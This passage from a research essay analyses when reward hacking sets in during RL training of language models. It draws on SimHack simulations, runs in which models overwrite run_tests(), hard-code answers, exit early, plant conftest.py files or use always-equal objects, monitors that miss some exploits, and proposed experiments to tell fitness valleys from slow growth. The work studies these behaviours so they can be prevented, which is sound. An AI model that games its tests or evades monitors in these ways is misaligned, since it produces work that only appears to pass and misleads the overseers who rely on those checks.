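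When the rise is slow, the measured onset also depends heavily on the threshold. The CHERRL experiments used 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result as the onset. For one exploit the 12 results fell within 4 training steps of each other, and for another they ranged from step 301 to step 443.

### How SimHack predicts onset

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 GRPO runs with more than 19 million rollouts. In 305 runs the model could overwrite run_tests(). In the other 20, the prompt showed some example tests, and code that passed only those examples earned the full reward, so the model could hard-code the answers.

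Their simulator, SimHack, replaces the language model with a table of probabilities. It works as follows.

1. Each programming problem starts with a probability for each of three behaviours: correct, hacking and other. For the overwrite runs, Deng and colleagues estimated these from 1,024 rollouts per problem, or about a million in total.
2. At each simulated training step, the simulator takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws rollouts at random from their current probabilities.
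3. Each rollout gets an advantage, calculated within its group as in GRPO.
4. The simulator then changes the logits for correct and hacking behaviour on every problem, including those outside the batch.

If Δ is the distance that training has already moved a logit, the update is

Δ_new = Δ + ρ·(A·Δ + b)

where ρ follows the learning rate. The multiplicative term A·Δ strengthens or weakens an existing shift. The additive term b can start a shift from zero. (The full version also smooths the updates, as momentum does.)

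A and b represent the influence between problems. Each problem-behaviour pair has a sender vector and a receiver vector, both fitted to recorded runs. The simulator averages the sender vectors of the correct and hacking rollouts in the batch, weighted by advantage. The effect on any problem is the dot product of this average and the problem's receiver vector.

When there is only one problem and only the exploit earns reward, the hacking rollouts contribute an average signal of √(x(1 − x)). Converting the change in the logit into a change in probability multiplies this by x(1 − x). The additive term alone therefore gives b·[x(1 − x)]^(3/2), which is the GRPO growth law for a one-step exploit.

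SimHack has no variable for partial exploits. On a level plateau this should reduce its accuracy only slightly, because a k-step exploit grows like a one-step exploit but up to k times as fast, and the fitted constants can account for that factor. In a valley, attempts recover because their success rate rises during training. SimHack would have more trouble reproducing this, because a single hacking category can't represent that rise.

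To test the simulator, Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6B model under one recipe, then used it to predict onset for the 4B model under eight recipes. They compared the simulator's errors with those of a method that needs more compute, which runs the real training five times and uses the median onset to predict the median of five further runs.

| Recipe for the 4B model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
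|---|---|---|
| Random order, first shuffle | 13% | 17% |
| Random order, second shuffle | 14% | 28% |
| Most hacked problems first | 8% | 27% |
| Most hacked problems last | 18% | 45% |
| Easiest problems first | 10% | 9% |
| 32 rollouts per problem instead of 16 | 19% | 40% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8% | 22% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes by onset better than the five real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. The zeros in the lower-learning-rate row are probably an artefact. Deng and colleagues use the last training step as the onset of any run that never reaches 50%, so if no run reached that level, every prediction would have zero error. Without that row, the average errors are 13% and 27%.

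The result shows that someone can predict onset fairly well without tracking partial exploits, even across a sevenfold difference in model size. The result is weak evidence against valleys, because the reward rule in these runs didn't allow any. SimHack is also very flexible, with about 8,000 fitted numbers for each dimension of its vectors, so it could be accurate under more than one mechanism of growth.

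If onsets follow a bell curve, a typical difference of 27% between two medians, each of five real runs, means that single runs of the same recipe vary by roughly 45% around their average. The earlier plateau calculation gave a variation of 22% if each complete exploit makes the next 1.1 times as likely, and 58% if it makes the next twice as likely. The figure for the real runs lies between these two, so random sampling of a rare exploit could account for the observed scatter.

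### Slow growth from a rare start

The overwrite runs in *Steering RL Training* (December 2025) allow a rough test of slow growth. Qwen3-4B was trained for 200 steps on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems, of which it initially solved about 20%. It learned to hack in every run with the loophole and no countermeasures. After training, it exploited the loophole in 79% of its answers to new problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but still wrote its own test function.

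The starting rate of 0.09% gives roughly the observed onset. Because the model already solves 20% of the problems, an exploit's gain over honest work is s = 0.8. Under the plain-gradient law, a one-step exploit then takes 1,124/s, or about 1,405 units of training time. This is about 140 updates at ten units per update, the speed that reproduced Wu and Tang's rebound. An exploit with two equally rare steps takes 634/s, or about 80 updates. The observed onset of 80 to 100 updates lies in this range, so the delay can be explained without a valley. However, the speed comes from other models and the 0.09% includes failed attempts, so the predicted onset could be too early or too late by a factor of two.

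Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting hack rate can go with a later onset. This could still be consistent with slow growth, because the growth laws depend on the rate of complete exploits, and the hack rate measures something broader. They count a rollout as a hack if its run_tests() is strictly weaker than the real test suite, which typically has dozens of cases. A rollout with three sensible tests written in good faith will often count. Before training, the hack rate may therefore consist largely of step A without step B, and a model with more of these partial exploits could easily have fewer complete ones. The interaction between the steps would then explain why the starting rate predicts onset so badly, even without a valley.

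The average rate also does not show how exploits are distributed across problems. An average of 0.09% over 992 problems could mean a rate of 0.09% on every problem, or about 9% on ten problems and zero on the rest. If the rate on each problem grows in proportion to its square, total exploits initially grow about a hundred times as fast in the second case. SimHack starts from the rate on each problem, which may be one reason why it succeeds where the average rate fails.

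Prime Intellect's keyword runs show that rarer words take longer to spread, and its changes to the prompt probably also affected timing by changing how often the model used the rewarded word at the start. In the 1B model, the exploit of a hidden bonus for "silver" took hold at step 64 with no extra instruction, and at step 41 when the prompt said not to write about metals or metallic colours. Prime Intellect suggests that naming metals made the model more likely to use the word, despite the prohibition. In a 3B model, the same instruction moved onset from step 66 to step 53. Telling the models they could optimise for any scoring pattern brought onset forward to step 51 in the 1B model but delayed it in the 3B model, where the exploit hadn't taken hold by step 100. These appear to be single runs, so the first result deserves much weight only because both models showed it.

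### Competition with honest reward

Deng and colleagues found that training on the easiest problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. They suggest that this happens because the hard problems come later, when few correct solutions are left to compete with the exploit.

The timing fits this explanation. At 16 problems per training step, one pass through the 992 problems takes 62 steps, so under the easiest-first recipe the hardest problems arrive together shortly before step 62. If their arrival triggers the takeover, onset should vary little between runs. Of the seven recipes with a nonzero error, easiest-first had the most regular onset. Onset was least regular under the recipe that left until last the problems hacked most often, whose prompts readily produce the exploit.

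Wong and colleagues also found less hacking when the training set included easier problems, and Prime Intellect's hidden keyword spread most slowly when the model could still improve at the visible task. These results make competition the best-supported influence on onset apart from the starting rate. The two recipes that include easy problems had opposite effects because one mixed them in throughout training and the other used them up early.

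Honest learning can also help an exploit if the exploit tends to accompany good answers. CHERRL measures this tendency over the first 60 training steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer contains the rewarded feature divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. A ratio below 1 means the feature tends to accompany bad answers.

| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Onset | Odds ratio |
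|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health advice | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health advice | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |

Exploits with higher ratios generally took over sooner. Moya and colleagues described this side effect mathematically. An update that favours good answers also favours whatever comes with them. But there are only six settings, and the ratio is imprecise. For the three-part format, it rises from 0.86 to 1.01 when calculated over 30 steps instead of 60. Self-praise may also simply have been rare at the start. The CHERRL study suggests rarity as the reason two other settings, a polite tone in instruction following and the three-part format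 in health advice, never led to hacking.

A larger bonus brought onset forward, but less than proportionally. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for "feel free" from step 133 to step 70, and for the three-part format only from step 316 to step 262. GRPO's normalisation would weaken the effect, because a larger bonus also increases the standard deviation it is divided by.

The three-part format comes closest to a multi-step exploit, since an answer with only two of the parts presumably earns no bonus. It spread gradually, taking about 140 training steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whereas "feel free" rose from 20% to 60% in 18. The format's difficulty explains this slow rise better than the number of parts it requires. When asked directly for the format, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The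 k-step equations do predict a slower final rise for exploits with more steps, but the predicted slowdown is much smaller than the observed one.

### Spread between prompts

An exploit that earns reward on one problem increases hacking overall only if the model then tries it on others. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four orders of the same problems that should slow this spread. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The initial model, the reward rule and the steps of the exploit were the same throughout. If hacking begins twice as late in one run as in another, the delay is therefore not evidence of a valley unless both runs used the same order.

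In the hard-coding runs, most code that passed only the visible examples early in training was simply wrong. Obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. This suggests that behaviours spread when they earn reward on many problems. A mistaken algorithm that happens to pass one problem's examples is useless on the next, whereas returning the printed answers works on every problem, so rewards from hundreds of problems can reinforce the same habit.

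SimHack identified the problems whose exploits had the strongest influence on other problems. One of the top three was a grid-colouring problem for which the model had written a chain of conditions that returned the answer to each example and 0 for any other input. Deng and colleagues inferred this influence from the fitted vectors, and the examples they print are illustrations, so the ranking is a guide to which problems to inspect. Testing the influence of a problem directly would mean removing it and repeating the training.

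Slow spread could also explain a failure to hack, as EleutherAI suspects of the Qwen3 models in its environment.

### A capability learned first

Beigi and colleagues argue that models learn to understand the test harness before they exploit it. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competitive programming problems with incomplete tests. The model could cheat with an object that compares equal to everything, an exit call or a conftest.py file. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass if it was wrong. Two other language models scored the answers.

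| What crossed its threshold | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests would accept it | 47 |
| Explaining how it could cheat the tests | 103 |
| All three together, on 35% of the cheating solutions | 124 |
| A hack rate of 25%, sustained | 164 |

Their headline lead of about 40 training steps is the gap between the last two rows. Predicting acceptance alone came almost 120 steps before hacking. The exact leads depend on the thresholds, but the combined score also predicted differences in later hacking that the current hack rate did not. When hacking was below 5% but the score was high, the hack rate 20 steps later averaged 37%, compared with 25% when hacking was already between 15% and 30% but the score was low.

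If such a capability raises the probability of every step at once, it works like the written plans discussed earlier and leaves few partial exploits for selection to act on. But the order of events doesn't establish that the model needed the capability first. In one example, the model submits an always-equal object at step 40 and treats it as a correct solution, acknowledging that it isn't one only at step 140. In that case the exploit came before the understanding, and practice at hacking may have taught the model to explain it.

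A second experiment is similarly ambiguous. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to a reward based on complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, while the combined score hardly changed. When they brought back the faulty tests 80 steps later, hacking passed the 25% threshold within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They see this as a sign that the capability had survived. But hacking was also growing from a starting rate of 3% this time, and that alone would produce the same ratio of waits if the original starting rate was about 0.4% under the plain-gradient law, or about 0.1% under the GRPO law.

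An intervention on the trained model gives better evidence that the capability matters. Beigi and colleagues removed directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding questions fell only from 61% to 59%. The model also failed more often in ordinary ways, so the directions aren't specific to cheating. This shows that the trained model uses the capability when it hacks, but not how the first exploits arose.

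The number of parts in an exploit had no obvious effect on timing here. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three exploits at step 180, the model switched to the third. Sixty steps later, conftest.py exploits appeared in 54% of rollouts when only they worked, and exit calls, which have only one part, appeared in 49% when only they worked. The model was already hacking heavily at step 180, so it may have learned both exploits by then. The reward also counted the fraction of tests passed, so partial success earned some reward, which makes a fitness valley less likely.

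### Looking for a valley in the overwrite runs

The environment in *Steering RL Training* could in principle have a valley, because the model's run_tests() replaces the real one. Attempts rose together with successful exploits in these runs, and *Steering RL Training* reports no decline beforehand. This is only weak evidence against a valley, because attempts were so rare at the start that a further fall would not show on the plot. Wu and Tang could see a retreat because so many of their early rollouts rewrote the tests.

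One run came close to testing a valley by accident. Its monitor penalised exploits but missed about 10% of them. A penalised exploit earned 0.5, the same as a wrong answer with correct formatting, and an undetected one earned 3.5, the same as a correct solution. Exploits therefore earned 0.8 on average, while honest rollouts with a 20% solve rate would earn 1.1. Several exploits escaped detection around step 50, and exploits rose to roughly 20% of rollouts by about step 100, although they should have declined based on these averages.

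The run supports the earlier calculation that an exploit can cross a valley on unsolved problems even when the valley looks too deep on average. On those problems, a penalised exploit earned no less than the rest of its group, and an undetected one earned far more. But this is only one run, and its first successes came by chance.

A second countermeasure used a perfect monitor to remove every successful exploit from the training data, yet attempts to overwrite the tests became more frequent, and exploits rose slowly to 0.9%. Partial exploits can explain this. Suppose 20 of every 100 attempts contain correct code, and half of the other 80 pass their own lax tests. The monitor removes those 40. Of the remaining 60, 20 are correct, a success rate of 33%. Rollouts without a test function still succeed only 20% of the time, so training favours step A even though no successful exploit contributes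 to an update. Penalising the exploits instead of removing them keeps them in the comparison as failures, and in those runs hacking stayed near zero.

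## Measurements that would tell a valley from slow growth

The recorded runs can't distinguish between a valley, a plateau and a one-step exploit, but four measurements could. The predictions below come from the plain-gradient equations, so their directions are more reliable than their exact values.

### Counting the steps separately

The easiest test to run needs only saved rollouts. For the overwrite exploit, a script checks whether the code defines run_tests() (step A) and then runs that function on a placeholder solution that always returns 0. If the function accepts the placeholder, step B is present too. Deng and colleagues already make this check, but they combine its result with two others in a single label.

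Suppose both steps start at 5%, the honest solve rate is 20% and each update uses 1,024 rollouts. The table compares the first ten updates with ten about 33 updates later.

| Explanation | Rollouts with step A | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Valley | 512, then 307 | 26, then 18 |
| Plateau | 512, then about 640 | 26, then 40 |
| One step (the model writes both parts together) | 512, then 518 | 26, then 32 |

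The changes in complete exploits wouldn't settle the question alone, because each is smaller than two standard errors. The frequency of step A falls by about seven standard errors in the valley and rises by almost four on the plateau. It hardly changes in the one-step case, because the rollouts with step A alone are ordinary tests that training doesn't favour.

A control run with a harness that ignores the model's run_tests() would measure how much honest learning changes the number of tests. Only the difference between the two runs would count as evidence.

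Counting the print-only functions in Wu and Tang's runs could show whether these functions survived a fitness valley or grew all along as a separate behaviour. With the starting values used earlier to reproduce the runs' timing, the valley account predicts that the count, summed over five seeds, falls from about 61 in steps 1 to 5 to about 54 in steps 11 to 15. If print-only functions were a one-step exploit that took over at step 25, the count would rise from about 33 to about 62 between the same two periods.

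### The spread of onset between seeds

The second test repeats the same training run with different random seeds. If the latent period is a wait for one rare discovery, onset times are roughly exponential and their standard deviation is close to their mean. If it consists of k successive waits of equal average length, the standard deviation is the mean divided by √k, which is 71% of the mean for two waits and 58% for three. The spread is narrower when the exploit grows steadily from a behaviour that the model already samples often.

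The number of seeds needed depends on which explanations are being compared. The figures below assume a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Comparison | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| One rare wait, or steady growth with a spread of 20% of the mean | 4 |
| One rare wait, or steady growth with a spread of 45% | 7 |
| One wait, or two in sequence | about 25 |
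| Two waits, or three | about 70 |

These figures assume that the analyst fits a gamma distribution, which describes the sum of k exponential waits and has k as its shape parameter. An analyst who instead divided the standard deviation by the mean would need about 55 seeds to tell one wait from two, because a few very long waits dominate the standard deviation. With ten runs per recipe, the SimHack data could support the first two comparisons but not the others.

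Onset also includes the time the exploit takes to spread after its discovery. If an exponential wait averages 100 updates and the spread always takes another 100, the standard deviation of onset is half its mean, the same ratio as for four equal exponential waits in sequence. Recording the first complete exploit as well as the onset would separate the wait from the spread. For runs that end without hacking, counting the last training step as the onset makes onset times seem to vary less than they do. A survival analysis would treat the onset in these runs as unknown but later than the last step.

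Researchers should fix the threshold for onset before they look at the curves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* fixes 12 threshold pairs in advance, and five of its authors checked the resulting onset windows in a blinded audit.

The spread in waiting times doesn't establish whether a model crossed a valley. A very rare one-step exploit would also produce a wide spread, and the spread can be narrow even with a valley, because a model that makes many attempts can cross it at a fairly regular time.

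### Restarting from saved checkpoints

The third test is whether a run gets closer to hacking during the latent period. It is based on experiments with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* described in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008). Lenski's long-term evolution experiment began in 1988 with twelve populations from a single clone. They live on a little glucose in a medium that also contains a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take up when oxygen is present. The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations and can revive the cells later.

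For more than 30,000 generations, no population used the citrate. Citrate users appeared in one population by generation 31,500 and took over after generation 33,000. By then, each population had produced billions of mutations in a genome of about 4.6 million base pairs, so every ordinary single mutation must have occurred many times in each. Either citrate use needed one extraordinarily rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations had first made citrate use reachable.

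Blount and colleagues revived cells from different points in the successful population's history and let them evolve again. If success depended only on a rare mutation, it should be equally common whichever generation the cells came from. If earlier mutations had made success more likely, cells from later generations should succeed more often. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reprints the study with the results of three such replays.

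| Conditions | Cultures | Gained citrate use | Generation of the starting cells | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original medium, about 3,700 more generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500–32,500 | 0.009 |
| Citrate plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000–32,500 | 0.0007 |
| Citrate plates with far more cells, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000–32,000 | 0.08 |

Blount and colleagues obtained the p-values by shuffling the successes among the cultures a million times and counting how often their average generation was at least as late as the real one. The three experiments together gave a p-value below 0.0001, which rules out a mutation that was equally likely in every generation.

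They then measured how much the rate of gaining citrate use had changed. None of 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain gained it. An expected count of three would give zero about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit on the original rate is 3 in 8.4 trillion, or 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. Later clones that had already produced citrate users had a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³. An unrelated mutation occurred at the same rate in both groups, so the later cells weren't just more prone to mutate.

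The replays distinguish a rare event from a gradual build-up, but they don't show that the population crossed a valley, because the preparatory mutations might have been useful in their own right. Blount's later genome sequencing suggests there were at least two such mutations. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) still describes it as unclear why citrate use took so long, and *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) questions whether the result shows historical contingency.

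For a language model, the procedure is to save checkpoints throughout the latent period, start many runs from each with new sampling seeds, and measure how much longer each run takes to start hacking the reward. The explanations predict different patterns in the remaining times.

| Explanation | Remaining wait from later checkpoints |
|---|---|
| One rare discovery | The same from every checkpoint before the discovery |
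| Slow growth | One update shorter for each update already completed |
| Valley with enough attempts | Shorter, even where complete exploits are rarer than at the start |
| Valley where attempts have died out | Longer, and many runs never hack |

The third row is the most distinctive. In the earlier valley example with h = 0.2, complete exploits were half as common at time 530 as at the start. The remaining wait had nevertheless fallen from 2,050 to 1,520, because the few attempts still being made succeeded twice as often. For a one-step exploit, halving the rate would roughly double the remaining wait.

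The choice of which individuals to restart from can bias the result of a replay. In *Summarizing Populations*, Escondo and Ferguson evolved simulated populations of 1,000 bit strings and restarted them 100 times from each saved generation. Compared with restarts from the whole population, restarts from copies of the most common type underestimated the chance of reaching the fittest type, while restarts from ancestors of the eventual winner overestimated it.

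A training checkpoint can be a complete snapshot if it includes the optimiser's state and the position in the prompt order as well as the weights. Replaying only the runs that hacked can still introduce selection bias, so some checkpoints should come from runs that didn't. The learning rate should also stay constant. Deng and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate over the run and would make late restarts look further from hacking than they are. Tracking an unrelated rare behaviour, as in the citrate study, would help show whether later checkpoints simply produce more varied output.

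Detecting a rise from 20% to 50% in the share of restarts in which the model hacks within a fixed time takes about 40 restarts per checkpoint, or 200 runs for five checkpoints. Deng and colleagues report an average of 49 GPU-hours per Qwen3-4B run, so the test would use about 9,800 GPU-hours, more than their whole dataset took. It would be more practical on a much smaller model.

### Changing only the reward for a partial exploit

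The first three tests measure training without altering the landscape. The fourth varies the reward for step A alone, from a penalty through zero to a small bonus. If partial exploits play no part in the latent period, changing this reward shouldn't shift the onset of the full exploit much.

Suppose the complete exploit earns 1, step A alone earns −c, and everything else earns 0. Step A pays on average if q exceeds c(1 − q), so the break-even penalty is

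c = q/(1 − q)

With q at 8%, this is 0.087. At the start of training, step A should become more common if the penalty is below 0.087 and less common if it is above. This is the safest of the numerical predictions here because it doesn't depend on the growth law or the learning rate.

The effect on onset is much larger once the penalty passes that point. In the table, both steps start at 8%, so x0 is 0.64%. The last column compares the wait to that for a one-step exploit with the same x0.

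| Reward for step A alone | Lowest rate of step A | Wait relative to the one-step exploit |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 8% (never falls) | 0.5 |
| 0 | 8% (never falls) | 0.7 |
| −0.1 | just under 8% | 0.9 |
| −0.25 | 4.2% | 1.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.9% | 5.4 |
| −1 | 0.08% | about 43 |

The shape of this curve would also show whether training resembles valley crossing in a population. In the theory of Weissman and colleagues, doubling the fitness disadvantage of the intermediate in a deep valley doubles the wait for tunneling. Here, doubling the penalty from 0.25 to 0.5 triples the wait, and doubling it again to 1 multiplies the wait by about eight.

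### An experiment with two keywords

All four tests could be run in an extension of Prime Intellect's keyword experiment. The model again writes forest stories, but it earns the hidden reward only if a story contains two particular words. Depending on the version of the experiment, the first word alone earns a penalty, nothing or a bonus. The second word alone earns nothing. A control rewards a single word that, at the start of training, appears in stories as often as the pair does.

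If two words each appear in 8% of stories, as "forgotten" did, and occur independently, 0.64% of stories contain both. If the control takes 45 steps, about as long as "ocean" took from a slightly lower starting rate, the pair should take about 30 steps without a penalty, 77 with a penalty of 0.25 and 244 with a penalty of 0.5. Without a penalty, the GRPO law predicts about 34 steps instead of 30.

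The experimenter should also vary the starting rates while keeping their product the same. Suppose a common word appears in 32% of stories and a rare one in 2%, so the pair again starts at 0.64%. Without a penalty, the pair takes about 36 steps. The experimenter then penalises one of the two words by 0.25 when it appears alone.

- If the penalty falls on the rare word, 32% of the stories with that word also contain the common one. Using the rare word pays from the start, and onset moves only to about step 44.
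- If the penalty falls on the common word, only 2% of the stories with that word also contain the rare one. The common word falls from 32% of stories to about 0.05%, and the pair wouldn't take over in a run of ordinary length.

The two versions use the same words and have the same joint probability, so a growth law based on x0 alone predicts the same onset for both. A large difference in onset would be strong evidence that interaction between the steps can delay an exploit.

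Penalising stories that contain only one of the two words would test whether the model gets trapped by choosing the words independently. With a penalty of 0.25, each word is worth using only if the other appears in more than one story in six. Both start at 8%, so if the model chooses them independently, both should decline and never return. If it instead learns to add the second word once the first is in the story, the pair can recover.

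Prime Intellect gives the cost of a 100-step run as $0.64. Running five reward levels and the control, with 25 seeds each and 300 steps per run, would cost roughly $290. The first test would use word counts from every update, and the second would use the 25 seeds. Restarts from saved checkpoints would cost extra.

The trainer should subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Under GRPO's full normalisation, which does both, the penalties would increase the standard deviation and shrink the advantage of complete exploits. This would delay the exploit's onset even without a valley.

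Shared parameters are a harder problem, as the side effects of rewarding "Tuesday" showed. If both keywords belong to the same kind of story, an update that favours one also favours the other, and the pair will spread faster than the equations predict. Repeating the experiment with several pairs, and tracking unrewarded words with similar starting rates, would show how large this effect is. The control also needs several words, because "copper" and "ocean" took almost the same time even though their measured starting rates differed by half.

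Any association between the two words before training changes the predictions. If the second word appears in 8% of all stories but in 20% of those with the first, x0 is 1.6% instead of 0.64% and the break-even penalty rises from 0.087 to 0.25. A penalty meant to create a valley might then fail to create one. The experimenter therefore has to measure how often the words occur together instead of multiplying their separate rates.

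The 640 stories that Prime Intellect seems to have sampled would be too few for this. A pair with a true rate of 0.64% would appear in about four of them, and four appearances are compatible with rates from 0.17% to 1.6%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate requires about 100 appearances, or 15,600 stories, slightly more than one 100-step run generates. Importance sampling would need fewer, but it greatly underestimated EleutherAI's early exploit rates, so direct counting is safer. If a pair never appears in n stories, its rate is below about 3/n, by the rule from the citrate study. For 15,600 stories the limit is 0.02%, and under the plain-gradient law a one-step exploit at that rate would still need about 30 times as long to take over as one at 0.64%.
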